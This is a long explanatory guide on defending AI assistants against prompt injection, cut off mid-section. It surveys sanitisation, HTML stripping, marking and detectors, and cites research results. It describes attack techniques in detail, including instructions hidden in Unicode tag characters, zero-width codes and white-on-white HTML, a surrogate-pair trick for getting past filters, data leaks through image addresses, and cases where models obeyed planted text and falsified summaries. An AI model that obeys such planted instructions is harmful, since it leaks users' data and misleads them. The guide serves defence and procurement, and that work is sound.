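# How AI vendors filter, mark and judge untrusted text against prompt injection, and what buyers can require of them

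## What is prompt injection, and where can a vendor intervene?

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that leads a language model to follow instructions its operator or user did not give or approve. It is a risk for any product that gives a model outside text, such as an assistant that summarises email, a browser that reads web pages for its user or a recruitment tool that scores CVs. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the most serious risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this gap to security teams fighting injection so hard that few clean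 cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it is hard to check, and the ranking is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of harm done.

AI vendors can intervene at two points. Upstream safeguards work on untrusted content before the main model acts on it. Untrusted content is any text or media in the model's input that an outsider could have written or altered. Downstream controls, such as narrow permissions or a request for the user's approval, limit the harm once an injection has succeeded. The four common upstream safeguards are cleaning the input, stripping risky HTML, marking untrusted text, and having a second model judge it.

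### One stream of tokens

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, the application joins several texts into one sequence: the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), the employee's request, the email, and often the earlier conversation and the model's own intermediate reasoning. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides this input into a trusted prompt from the system's designer and untrusted data from documents, web pages or tool results. The model receives both parts in the same form, although the programmer can clearly tell them apart.

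Applications put special markers called role tags around each piece of text to show whether it came from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user and to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. But this ranking is only a learned tendency, and no separate software enforces it. Training also works against the ranking, because a useful assistant has to carry out requests in ordinary language, which can appear almost anywhere in its input.

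Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave an example that involves no attacker. They simulated an email client, told the model not to answer any requests found inside emails, and asked it for a summary. One email, from someone planning a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

They also defined a separation score to measure this kind of failure. Each test uses a short question whose answer contains a word that would otherwise be unlikely to appear, such as "murder" for a group of crows. They put the question once among the instructions and once inside the data. Of the cases where the word appears when the question is in the instructions, the score is the share where it does not appear when the question is in the data. A model that never followed instructions in its data would score 1, and one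 that did not distinguish data from instructions would score close to 0. Their dataset has 9,160 such cases, and no model they tested achieved high separation. Those models are now old, so the results are less useful today than the definition.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role tag surrounds a text. Since they wrapped identical text in every tag, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they relabelled real user messages as tool output, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that this was user text, and never more than 20 per cent that it came from a tool, so the style of the text outweighed its label. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across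 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, 2 per cent succeeded where the probes rated the injected command least like user text, and 70 per cent where they rated it most like user text. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not clear how far the figures apply to the largest commercial models.

### Direct and indirect injection

Anyone who can get text into the model's input can attempt a prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types into the product, perhaps to extract its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content the model reads for a user, such as an email, web page, file or tool result, and the user is the victim. The indirect kind is more difficult for a company that buys an assistant, because the attacker needs no account and the employee has done nothing unusual.

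*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The paper points out that an attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, send an email to an inbox that an assistant processes, or get a person to paste copied text into a chat. *Generative AI Models* (2024) notes that, unlike direct injection, indirect injection can displace the user's own request as well as the system prompt. Images can also carry instructions. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, warns that attackers may put injections in email attachments that need special processing, hoping the defences there are weaker. But Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough.

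Microsoft also distinguishes injections from vulnerabilities. All text in a model's input can influence the output by design, and the company treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. This matters to buyers because a vendor can accept that a summary is open to manipulation and still not consider it a security flaw that needs fixing.

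### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older fault, SQL injection. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. If an application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the input separately as a value, so the database engine cannot interpret it as an instruction. Processors offer comparable protection by marking regions of memory as non-executable.

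David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. The NCSC published the piece in December 2025. A database processes commands and values differently, and parameterised queries keep them apart. A language model predicts the next token from a single run of text, so engineers have no separate channel to which they could confine an outsider's words. Detection, training and marking are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

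David C prefers a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

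This argument shows that the architecture provides no guarantee, but it does not establish how often attacks must succeed, and models have improved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that simple commands planted on a web page, which early models often followed, are now much less effective, and that attackers have turned to messages resembling social engineering. Ye and colleagues attribute such progress to memorised attack patterns, which would leave models vulnerable to new phrasings. They treat stronger internal boundaries between roles as an open research problem, so the NCSC's position is best read as a judgement about current models rather than a proof about all future ones.

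The vendors do not claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI calls it a long-term challenge, likens it to the scams that target people, and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### A supplier's email, step by step

For example, a workplace assistant might be able to read an employee's mailbox and files and send messages. A supplier's email about a late delivery arrives, containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to disclose the names of the employee's files. The supplier may have written the instruction, or an intruder may have taken over the supplier's account. The employee sees nothing odd and asks for a summary. File names alone can reveal a planned takeover or a pending dismissal.

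Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found emails of this sort, phishing messages with hidden instructions that targeted AI assistants as well as human readers. OpenAI describes an email from 2025 that read like routine correspondence about a restructuring and asked the assistant to pass on an employee's name and address. In testing, the attack worked half of the time when the user made one particular request.

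The supplier's email goes through six steps, though the order varies by product and some products omit a step. The first is fetching, in which the application retrieves the message and, if its design allows, the attachments and linked pages. An outsider's text cannot inject anything if it never enters the model's input.

Two safeguards work at the cleaning step. Sanitisation removes or rewrites parts of the input, such as invisible characters, before the model reads it. Stripping risky HTML is a special case of sanitisation that removes formatting code that can hide a sentence from the employee, for example by making it white text on a white background. If cleaning removes the sentence, the later steps have nothing to catch. If the attacker had written it in plain view as ordinary business prose, a cleaning rule would have been unlikely to remove it.

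The third safeguard, spotlighting, is a form of marking. It transforms untrusted text so that the model can identify its source, and includes an instruction not to obey that text. Microsoft, which developed the technique, describes three versions: putting a delimiter before and after the text, inserting a special character throughout it, or encoding all of it. The request for file names still reaches the main model, but it is marked as untrusted.

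Judging uses a detector, a separate model that labels content as safe or as an injection. One type, the classifier, is trained on labelled examples and is usually much smaller than the main model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier. The other type, the judge, is a general language model prompted to assess the content or a proposed action. It can run before the main model reads the email and again when the main model proposes an action. A flag stops an attack only if the application acts on it, for example by blocking the email. OpenAI doubts that screening inputs usually catches well-developed attacks, because detecting them becomes like spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

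The main model then reads the remaining text and writes the summary. At this stage, the defense is the model developer's training, which is meant to stop the model from following the hidden sentence and searching the employee's files. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, attacks on ChatGPT fail at this point because the model refuses.

If the model follows the injected instructions despite its training, the attacker still has to get the file names out of the system. Sending data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and the ways it can happen depend on what actions the assistant can take. According to Microsoft, the model's answer might include an image whose web address contains the stolen data, and the employee's browser would send that data to the attacker's server as soon as it displayed the answer. A link or a tool call can serve the same purpose. Downstream controls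 apply at this step. OpenAI's control, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

### Who controls which step

Three parties share these steps. The model developer trains the language model. The application vendor sells a product built on a model, its own or another's. The buyer is the organisation that puts the product to work. A typical division looks like this:

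| Step | Model developer | Application vendor | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | No part | Decides which kinds of source the assistant can read | Connects mailboxes, folders and services |
| Cleaning | No part | Writes the rules for text and HTML | Can filter mail before the assistant sees it |
| Marking | Trains the model to respect roles | Chooses the marks and writes the system prompt | Usually no part |
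| Judging | May supply a detector | Chooses the detector and the response to a flag | Sometimes receives the alerts |
| Main model | Trains the model to resist injection | Chooses the model and version | Sometimes picks from a list |
| Actions | Trains the model to refuse some actions | Builds the tools, blocks and approval requests | Sets permissions and file labels |

One company may have two of these roles. OpenAI trains models and sells ChatGPT, and a buyer that builds its own assistant on a developer's model also does the application vendor's work. Microsoft's customers can label sensitive files and set a policy that stops its Copilot assistant from summarising them, which would limit the files exposed to an attack through the supplier's email.

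The divisions also matter when part of the product changes. *AI Insights* places responsibility on both the creators and the consumers of AI systems, and warns that safeguards and tests rarely transfer fully from one model version or vendor to another. If the application vendor replaces the main model, earlier tests of the marking step may no longer apply, even if the marking code is unchanged.

### Basic measures

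A deterministic measure always blocks a defined act, while a probabilistic one only makes an attack less likely to succeed. For example, an application that never loads images from outside addresses prevents any email from using them to leak data, however the email is worded. Spotlighting, classifiers and judges are probabilistic. Microsoft prefers deterministic measures where they exist, and David C recommends that designers put more weight on safeguards that do not rely on a language model. But the guarantee covers only the defined act, so blocking outside images does not prevent an attack from producing a false summary or sending out a file name through a permitted tool.

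A probabilistic measure has to be judged by numbers such as the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends on how the test defines that goal. A test might count the supplier's email as successful when the file names appear in the summary, or only when they reach the attacker. A low rate per attempt can also mislead, because at 2 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

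The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose a company's assistants read 10,000 emails a day and ten of them contain an injection. A detector that catches nine of the ten, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, will also flag about 100 harmless emails, so about eleven in twelve alerts will be false. A vendor can usually reduce missed injections by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, so a figure for only one of these errors is of little use in judging a detector.

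Tests also differ in the attacks they use. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence until it succeeds or the attempts run out. The choice of attack can completely change the result. When Ye and colleagues tried to make agents upload a secret file, standard injections succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on all but one of the models. The same command, with added text that exploited role confusion, succeeded in 56 to 70 per cent of attempts, although the researchers did not revise it between attempts. An adaptive attacker would have revised it, so the result of an adaptive test means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts the attacker had and how much the attacker knew about the defence.

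## What can input sanitisation remove, and what must it leave?

Most sanitisation uses fixed rules, which auditors can inspect and which run quickly with little compute. These rules act on the text's form (its characters, length and place in a file), so they reliably remove an injection only when the attack depends on an unusual form. Some newer sanitisers use a language model to decide what to delete. They can also remove injections written in ordinary sentences, but they delete some legitimate sentences by mistake.

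### Limits on type and length

An application can refuse kinds of input it does not need. If an assistant only summarises messages, the vendor can make it ignore archives, scripts and rare attachment formats, so an injection inside such a file never reaches the model. This partly addresses the British government's warning about attachments that need special processing. However, the assistant will also ignore legitimate files in those formats, such as a supplier's delivery schedule sent in an unusual spreadsheet format.

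Type limits work best on single fields. A field that accepts only a date in a fixed format cannot hold an instruction, however the attacker words it. An email body is free text, so no such format rule can keep instructions out of it.

A length limit leaves an attacker less room to repeat an instruction, but a single instruction, such as a request for file names, can fit on one line. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens in *PISanitizer* and noted that an injection makes up only a tiny part of such a text. Cutting a long document at a fixed point can also remove text the user needs, such as payment terms that may be on the last pages of a contract, while keeping an injection that an attacker put on the first page.

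### Characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often allows several ways of writing what looks like the same text. For example, é can be one character or a plain e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form, so that a later search for a word finds all of them. The milder version, NFC, merges only variants that Unicode treats as equivalent. A stronger version, NFKC, also replaces styled characters, such as circled or full-width letters, with plain ones. This exposes words that an attacker wrote in such letters to get past a filter.

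NFKC loses information, however. It changes 10² to 102 by turning the superscript into an ordinary digit. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers and recommends NFC for general text. A vendor can avoid the damage by searching a normalised copy and giving the model the original. Neither NFKC nor NFC replaces a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it resembles. NFKC also leaves invisible tag characters in place, according to trackr.live's security blog post *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, so removing them takes a separate rule.

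Unicode tag characters mirror the ordinary keyboard characters, but almost no font displays them. An attacker can write sentences in them without changing how an email looks. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security practitioners have documented since 2024 that several leading models read tag characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. Because these characters occupy one fixed range of numbers, a short program can delete them all.

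*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how even this rule can fail in practice. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and an attacker can put a complete pair between the two halves of another. A program that goes through the text only once deletes the inner pair, which joins the outer halves into a new tag character. AWS therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes, and also removes stray halves.

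Cleaning damages little legitimate text, and for most businesses the loss is negligible. The flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, so a model may interpret them as plain black flags after cleaning. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* describes a use that cleaning would disrupt more, in which a lecturer hides a watermark in an assignment brief to catch students who paste the brief into a chatbot.

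Zero-width characters are harder to remove safely. An attacker can use two of them as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, with eight invisible characters for each hidden letter. But one of the two, the zero-width non-joiner, also controls the shapes of letters in Persian. Behdad Esfahbod, a specialist in text display, wrote in a web standards discussion that removing it makes countless Persian words illegible. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) warns that Indic scripts and some emoji depend on a related character, the zero-width joiner.

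Graves recommends filters that target the patterns an encoding produces rather than a whole category of characters. For example, encoding a 12-character instruction takes 96 zero-width characters in a row, and no Persian word contains such a run. An attacker might avoid a filter for long runs by spreading the characters through a long email.

Direction controls need similar care. They can make text appear in a different order from the one the model reads, but documents that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English sometimes need them. The Unicode Consortium notes that software can also display hidden characters on request, so a vendor could show them to a reviewer before deciding what to delete.

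A rule that removes one encoding of hidden text does not stop the others. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes text hidden inside an emoji, and trackr.live warns that a rule for tag characters misses encodings that use variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol.

Graves tested how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic act on invisible text, using 30 trivia questions that each contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or a hint about the hidden text, no model followed the instruction in more than 1.1 per cent of cases. With a tool for running code, which a model can use to decode the characters, the rates ranged from 0 to 11 per cent. When the system prompt also pointed out the characters, Claude Opus 4 followed the instructions in tag characters every time. An outsider who sends an email,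 such as the supplier, does not control the system prompt, so the low figures are closer to that case. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the hidden instructions asked only for a harmless word.

Buyers should not assume that a vendor treats invisible text as a flaw. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that FireTail, a security company, found Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable to attacks using invisible characters, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted them. Google replied that the attack could lead only to social engineering, and OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) lists the case as one Google declined to patch. Google may have changed its position since, but filtering out invisible characters takes so little effort that a buyer can reasonably ask for it anyway.

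### PDFs, office files and hidden text

A model that takes only plain text needs a program to extract the text from files. A PDF contains instructions for drawing characters on a page, and the program works out the words and their order. A Word or Excel file is a compressed folder that holds the body text, comments and properties in separate parts. Extraction discards macros and other embedded programs. The vendor can also choose which text to keep, and if it keeps only the body text, an instruction in a comment, a speaker note or a hidden worksheet never reaches the model.

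But those places often hold what the user wants. Lawyers negotiate in comments and tracked changes, and the argument of a presentation may be in its notes. Extraction can also damage the text it keeps, for example by merging a table's columns or by including a struck-out sentence as if the author had kept it. It can hide evidence of an attack too. White text on a white background becomes ordinary text once extraction removes the colour, and a later check cannot detect that the employee never saw it.

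Metadata is information about a file, such as its author, title, keywords and dates. An attacker can write a sentence in several of these fields, and few employees open them. A summary rarely needs them, so leaving them out usually loses little. But an assistant may need the dates to tell an employee which version of a contract is newer. Office files can also carry their sensitivity labels in metadata. A vendor that strips the metadata before checking the label could disable the policy that keeps an assistant away from confidential documents. It is safer to keep the original file intact and omit the fields only from the text that goes to the model. Subject lines, file names and senders' names are metadata too, and an email assistant can hardly work without them.

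A check for text hidden from human readers has to run while the file still has its colours, sizes and positions. It can flag letters that match the background or are too small to read, and text outside the page or behind an image. HTML emails need a similar check with its own rules. A more thorough method turns the page into an image, reads it with character recognition, and compares the result with the extracted text. This would also expose a trick that the security company LayerX demonstrated on a web page, where a custom font showed visitors different words from those in the underlying code. PDF fonts allow the same mismatch.

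Plenty of hidden text is legitimate. A scanned PDF often has an invisible layer of recognised text that makes it searchable, and a filter that deletes this layer may leave the extractor with no text. Image descriptions for blind readers are also hidden. Running character recognition on the page instead takes extra computing and misreads some figures, which matters in an invoice. Visible text may also go unread, since a sentence on page 70 of an appendix passes every visibility check but may never be seen by an employee who asked for a summary.

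### Why pattern lists fail

A vendor can also search the text for suspicious phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. A list of such phrases stops copied attacks at almost no cost. But no character or phrase marks a sentence as an instruction. Geng and colleagues note that cleaning rules from web security do not carry over, because an injection works through its meaning. The same meaning can be worded in countless ways. The demand for file names in the supplier's email, for example, could be rewritten as a polite question, an item on a delivery checklist or a sentence in Portuguese. A vendor would need a list for every language the model understands, and each list would cover only the phrasings someone had thought of.

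Misspelled words also get past a list, because models can often still read them. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested this on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B still solved 81.5 per cent of them at one of the milder settings for shuffling characters.

A lesser-known phrasing can be more dangerous than the best-known one. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested several fixed attacks on an undefended agent that used the model gpt-oss-120b. A command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in 3.1 per cent of cases. An attack that used a heading to make its command look important succeeded in 26.5 per cent. Filtering out the well-known phrase would have stopped only the weaker attack. A vendor could also filter out the heading, but an attacker could then choose another.

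Longer keyword lists flag more legitimate mail. A supplier may ask a customer to disregard the previous invoice, and a security newsletter may quote an injection to warn its readers. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that even trained classifiers rely on such keywords, so they flag harmless text and miss attacks that avoid the usual words.

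### Sanitisers that use a model

Several research groups use a language model to sanitise text because it can take meaning into account. The model can extract only the data the task needs, or delete suspected instructions and keep everything else.

Yu and colleagues chose to extract only the data an agent needs, because tools tend to return more. An agent writing to a colleague needs an email address, but a contacts tool may also return a phone number, a description and comments, where an attacker could have left an instruction. When the agent decides to call a tool, their ParseData module prompts a model to specify what data to expect, in what format, and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts the matching data from the result, and the agent receives nothing else.

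This does not work when the task needs the whole text, as an email summary does. For such cases the researchers added CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the part that prompted the call. Otherwise the text passes.

The researchers tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. The results below are for ParseData followed by CheckTool. The attack success rates are for the strongest of three attacks, because their overall averages count runs without an attack as zero.

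| Model | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | Tasks completed without attack: both modules | Attack success rate: no defence | Attack success rate: both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| qwen3-32b | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The method nearly eliminated these attacks, but Qwen3-32b failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. CheckTool caused much of this loss, because the model often misclassified normal data as an attempt to trigger a tool and removed it. With ParseData alone, Qwen3-32b completed 63.9 per cent of tasks. Without the defence, all three models completed more of the user's tasks even under the strongest attack, but they also carried out the attacker's task in more than a fifth of cases.

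A downstream control in the same test had a model choose in advance which tools a task needed. This cut the attack success rate on gpt-oss-120b to 5.7 per cent without reducing the number of tasks completed. For many buyers, that may be better than a rate of 0.5 per cent with a fifth fewer tasks completed.

Yu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows its design. They also acknowledge that a plain false statement gets through. If a record gives the attacker's email address as the payee's, the payment goes to the attacker, because the address has the right format and triggers no unexpected tool call. A sentence that distorts a summary would probably pass CheckTool for the same reason.

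PISanitizer deletes instructions instead. It relies on attention, the mechanism through which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, receives the untrusted text together with an order to do whatever the text says. It produces a single token, so its obedience does no harm. If the text contains an effective instruction, that token should give the instruction a lot of weight. Each token k in the text gets a score:

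s(k) = the maximum over all layers l of [ (1/H) × the sum over heads h of a(k, l, h) ]

Here a(k, l, h) is the weight that attention head h in layer l gives to token k, and H is the number of heads in a layer. The score is the token's average weight across the heads of the layer where that average is highest. Averaging over all layers would dilute the signal, because many layers carry little information about instructions. The sanitiser smooths the scores along the text, joins nearby peaks into passages, and deletes the highest-scoring passage if its score exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections, then passes the remaining text to the main model. Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma, because an instruction strong enough to control a model also draws the attention that leads to its deletion.

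PISanitizer's developers tested it on six sets of long inputs. Without a defence, between 27 and 100 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the task and attack. With PISanitizer, at most 4 per cent did. On clean inputs, it removed less than one token on average, and task scores stayed the same. Under attack, about a fifth of the tokens it deleted were legitimate, and a tenth of the injected ones remained. Summary scores hardly changed, but the score for completing computer code fell from 0.42 to between 0.35 and 0.40. Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds per input.

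The main model in that comparison was also the small Llama model, which follows injections easily. Without any defence, GPT-5 followed at most 1 per cent of a standard set of injections when summarising, but 13 per cent when answering questions about research papers. How much sanitisation helps a strong model therefore depends on the task.

Geng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. They repeated the injection in several places, told the small model to stay idle, padded the instruction with meaningless tokens to break up the attention peaks, and ran automated searches for wording that would attract little attention. None of the six attacks succeeded more than 4 per cent of the time. But they were testing their own defence, used only one set of questions, and ran rather weak searches. Without the sanitiser, the attacks those searches produced succeeded only 62 per cent of the time, compared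 with 96 per cent for a standard search.

It is also unclear how PISanitizer would handle business email. Geng and colleagues assume that the data in a task generally contains no instructions, which is reasonable for the encyclopedia articles, government reports and code in their main tests. But business emails often contain legitimate instructions, such as to confirm a date or return a signed form. A model told to follow instructions in the text may give these a lot of attention too, and the sanitiser may delete them. In a separate test on an agent, PISanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 37 to 2 per cent, but the researchers did not report how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed.

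Their comparison with other sanitisers shows how large the damage can be. In one task, the model had to find which of 30 paragraphs matched a summary. With no attack present, it scored 1.0 without a sanitiser, 0.33 with DataFilter, a model trained to rewrite text without injections, and 0.27 with PromptLocate, which finds and removes suspected passages. The comparison comes from a competitor, and DataFilter was designed mainly for shorter texts.

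Zhong and colleagues also use attention to delete injected tokens, and report that their system resists adaptive attacks. But it reads the attention inside the main model, so a vendor that rents a closed model from a developer cannot use it without the developer's help. PISanitizer avoids this by running a separate model. Both systems have to process every input, including the vast majority that contain no attack. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) object to both this computation and the loss of meaning, and propose a detector instead in *Beyond Over-Refusal*.

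### Two versions of the supplier's email

Suppose the attacker writes the request for file names in tag characters. The email is short and has no attachments, so the limits on type and length let it through, and normalisation leaves the request in place. The rule for invisible characters then deletes the request, provided the vendor has avoided the Java mistake. The model reads only the message about the late delivery, and the employee loses nothing. The rule works however the attacker words the request. The vendor should still record the original email. trackr.live points out that application logs often contain only the cleaned text, and with such logs the company would never learn that someone had attacked it.

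In the second version, the attacker openly asks for a list of the customer's files, supposedly to help trace the delivery. There are no hidden or unusual characters to strip, no file to extract and no metadata to remove, and nothing matches a pattern list. ParseData cannot discard the sentence for having the wrong format, because the employee wants a summary of the whole message. CheckTool may catch it if the model responds by searching the files, and PISanitizer may delete it if it draws enough of the model's attention. But the message also contains a legitimate instruction, the supplier's request that the customer confirm a new delivery date. If the sanitiser removes both, the summary is safe but the employee doesn't learn that the supplier is waiting for an answer.

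## Which HTML is risky, and what does stripping it prevent?

HTML, the code behind web pages and most formatted email, poses two dangers. Inbound HTML, in the emails and pages the model reads, can contain instructions that the model reads but the employee can't see. Outbound HTML, in the model's answer, can send data to an attacker, because a browser displays an image by requesting it from the server named in the image's address. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simpler notation that the application converts into HTML, so Markdown carries the same risk. Vendors need separate measures for the two dangers, because an answer can still leak data after incoming email has been cleaned, and blocking images in the answer does not correct a false summary.

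### Where HTML hides text

An HTML document consists of text and of tags that tell the browser how to display it. Some parts never appear on the screen, such as comments, which are notes for programmers, and meta tags, which describe the page to search engines. Attributes, which sit inside a tag, hold details such as a link's destination or the alternative text that describes an image to blind readers. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tested eight ways of placing an injection, including in comments, meta tags, alternative text and the ARIA labels that screen readers use to announce buttons and menus.

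Styling can also hide ordinary text by changing its colour, size or position, as in PDFs. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes ways to do this in both formats, and argues that a detector should not depend on any particular hiding method. A vendor that checks only for white text will miss text hidden under an image.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how often websites hide instructions for AI systems. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrases, added pages from two search services for internet-connected servers, and checked the matches, partly by hand. They found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70 per cent were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, structured data for search engines and the headers a server sends before the page. Of the 4,608 in ordinary page elements, 2,703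 were hidden by styling and 236 were visible. Most of the rest had disappeared before the researchers loaded the page.

Many site owners wrote these injections to deter or expose programs that copy their content, and only 13 of the injections tried to obtain data. The study searched for stock phrases, so it probably missed injections written as ordinary prose. People have less reason to hide those, so the study may overstate the hidden share.

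Visible text was much more common in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 classed 37.8 per cent of the injections it saw on live websites as visible. Just under a fifth were in HTML attributes, and 16.9 per cent used styling to remove the text from display. Unit 42 does not say how many pages these percentages are based on, so they are weak evidence of the exact proportions, but they suggest that attackers often don't hide their injections.

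Unit 42 describes twelve cases. In one, a scam advertisement for military glasses came with 24 injections, hidden in different ways, that told an AI reviewer to approve it. Other pages told agents to buy running shoes or to send $5,000 to an attacker's payment account. A fake betting site put its injection in visible text in the footer, where few visitors look. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working advertisement reviewer. Its parent company sells products that block these pages. The cases are good evidence of what attackers try, but not of how often they succeed.

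Injection attempts may be increasing. Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, a figure that Khodayari and colleagues cite. Google drew on two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

### Forcepoint's invoice test

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney, who works for the email security vendor Forcepoint, reports a 2026 laboratory test of how hidden text can affect a summary. He used an Outlook add-in that sent each email to a script, which merged the headers and body into one string and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5. In the system prompt, the model was told only that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email.

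The test email was about an invoice. The recipient saw 537 characters, and another 472 were hidden in white text at size zero. The hidden text contained a false date, an amount more than five times the real one, and an instruction to the model not to mention the notice. Gibney set the criteria in advance and ran the clean and altered emails ten times each.

| Content of the summary | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
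|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date of 3 September 2026 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of the person in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline of 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Gibney's ten successes were close to repetitions of a single trial, because he set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. He used one message and one model, and deliberately left out every recommended safeguard. The test shows that a hidden paragraph can replace the visible facts in a summary, but not how often this would happen in commercial assistants. He also did not try the same instruction in visible text. Hiding it kept the reader from seeing it, but the model might have obeyed a visible version just as readily.

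Deleting all invisible text would have stopped this attack. Measures against data leaks would have made no difference, because no data left the mailbox. Outlook offered little protection. Its editor stripped most hiding styles from text pasted into a new message, but the styles arrived intact when a program sent the email.

### Deleting the tags but keeping the text

Vendors usually filter inbound HTML with an allowlist of tags. They keep a few, such as paragraphs, headings, lists, tables and links, and delete all other tags, all comments and nearly all attributes. An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden tags because browsers tolerate nonstandard tags, and Khodayari and colleagues found injections in a few of those.

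However, deleting an HTML tag doesn't always remove the text inside it. Many programs that convert HTML to plain text delete the tag and keep the text. In Forcepoint's email, such a program would remove the code that made the text white and tiny but leave the false amount as an ordinary sentence. The model would read the same words, with less evidence that someone had hidden them.

Converting a page to plain text can make a model more likely to follow injections than leaving the HTML in. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four forms. The models followed 3.9 per cent of the injections in plain text and 1.1 per cent in HTML, even though the HTML also contained the comments and attributes that conversion removes. The smallest models followed 8.0 per cent in plain text. The researchers attribute the difference to clues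 in the markup that a passage is hidden, which conversion destroys.

Part of the difference arose because the HTML was often too long for the models, and 20.3 per cent of the HTML runs ended in an error. Counting only completed runs raises the rate for HTML to 1.4 per cent, still well below the rate for plain text. A snapshot of the page as a browser displays it did as well as HTML, at 1.1 per cent, with errors in only 3.5 per cent of runs. The test covered only summaries, and an agent with tools might behave differently.

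A converter therefore has to identify invisible elements while the styling is still there, delete them and their text, and only then remove the tags.

### Comparing the displayed page with its source

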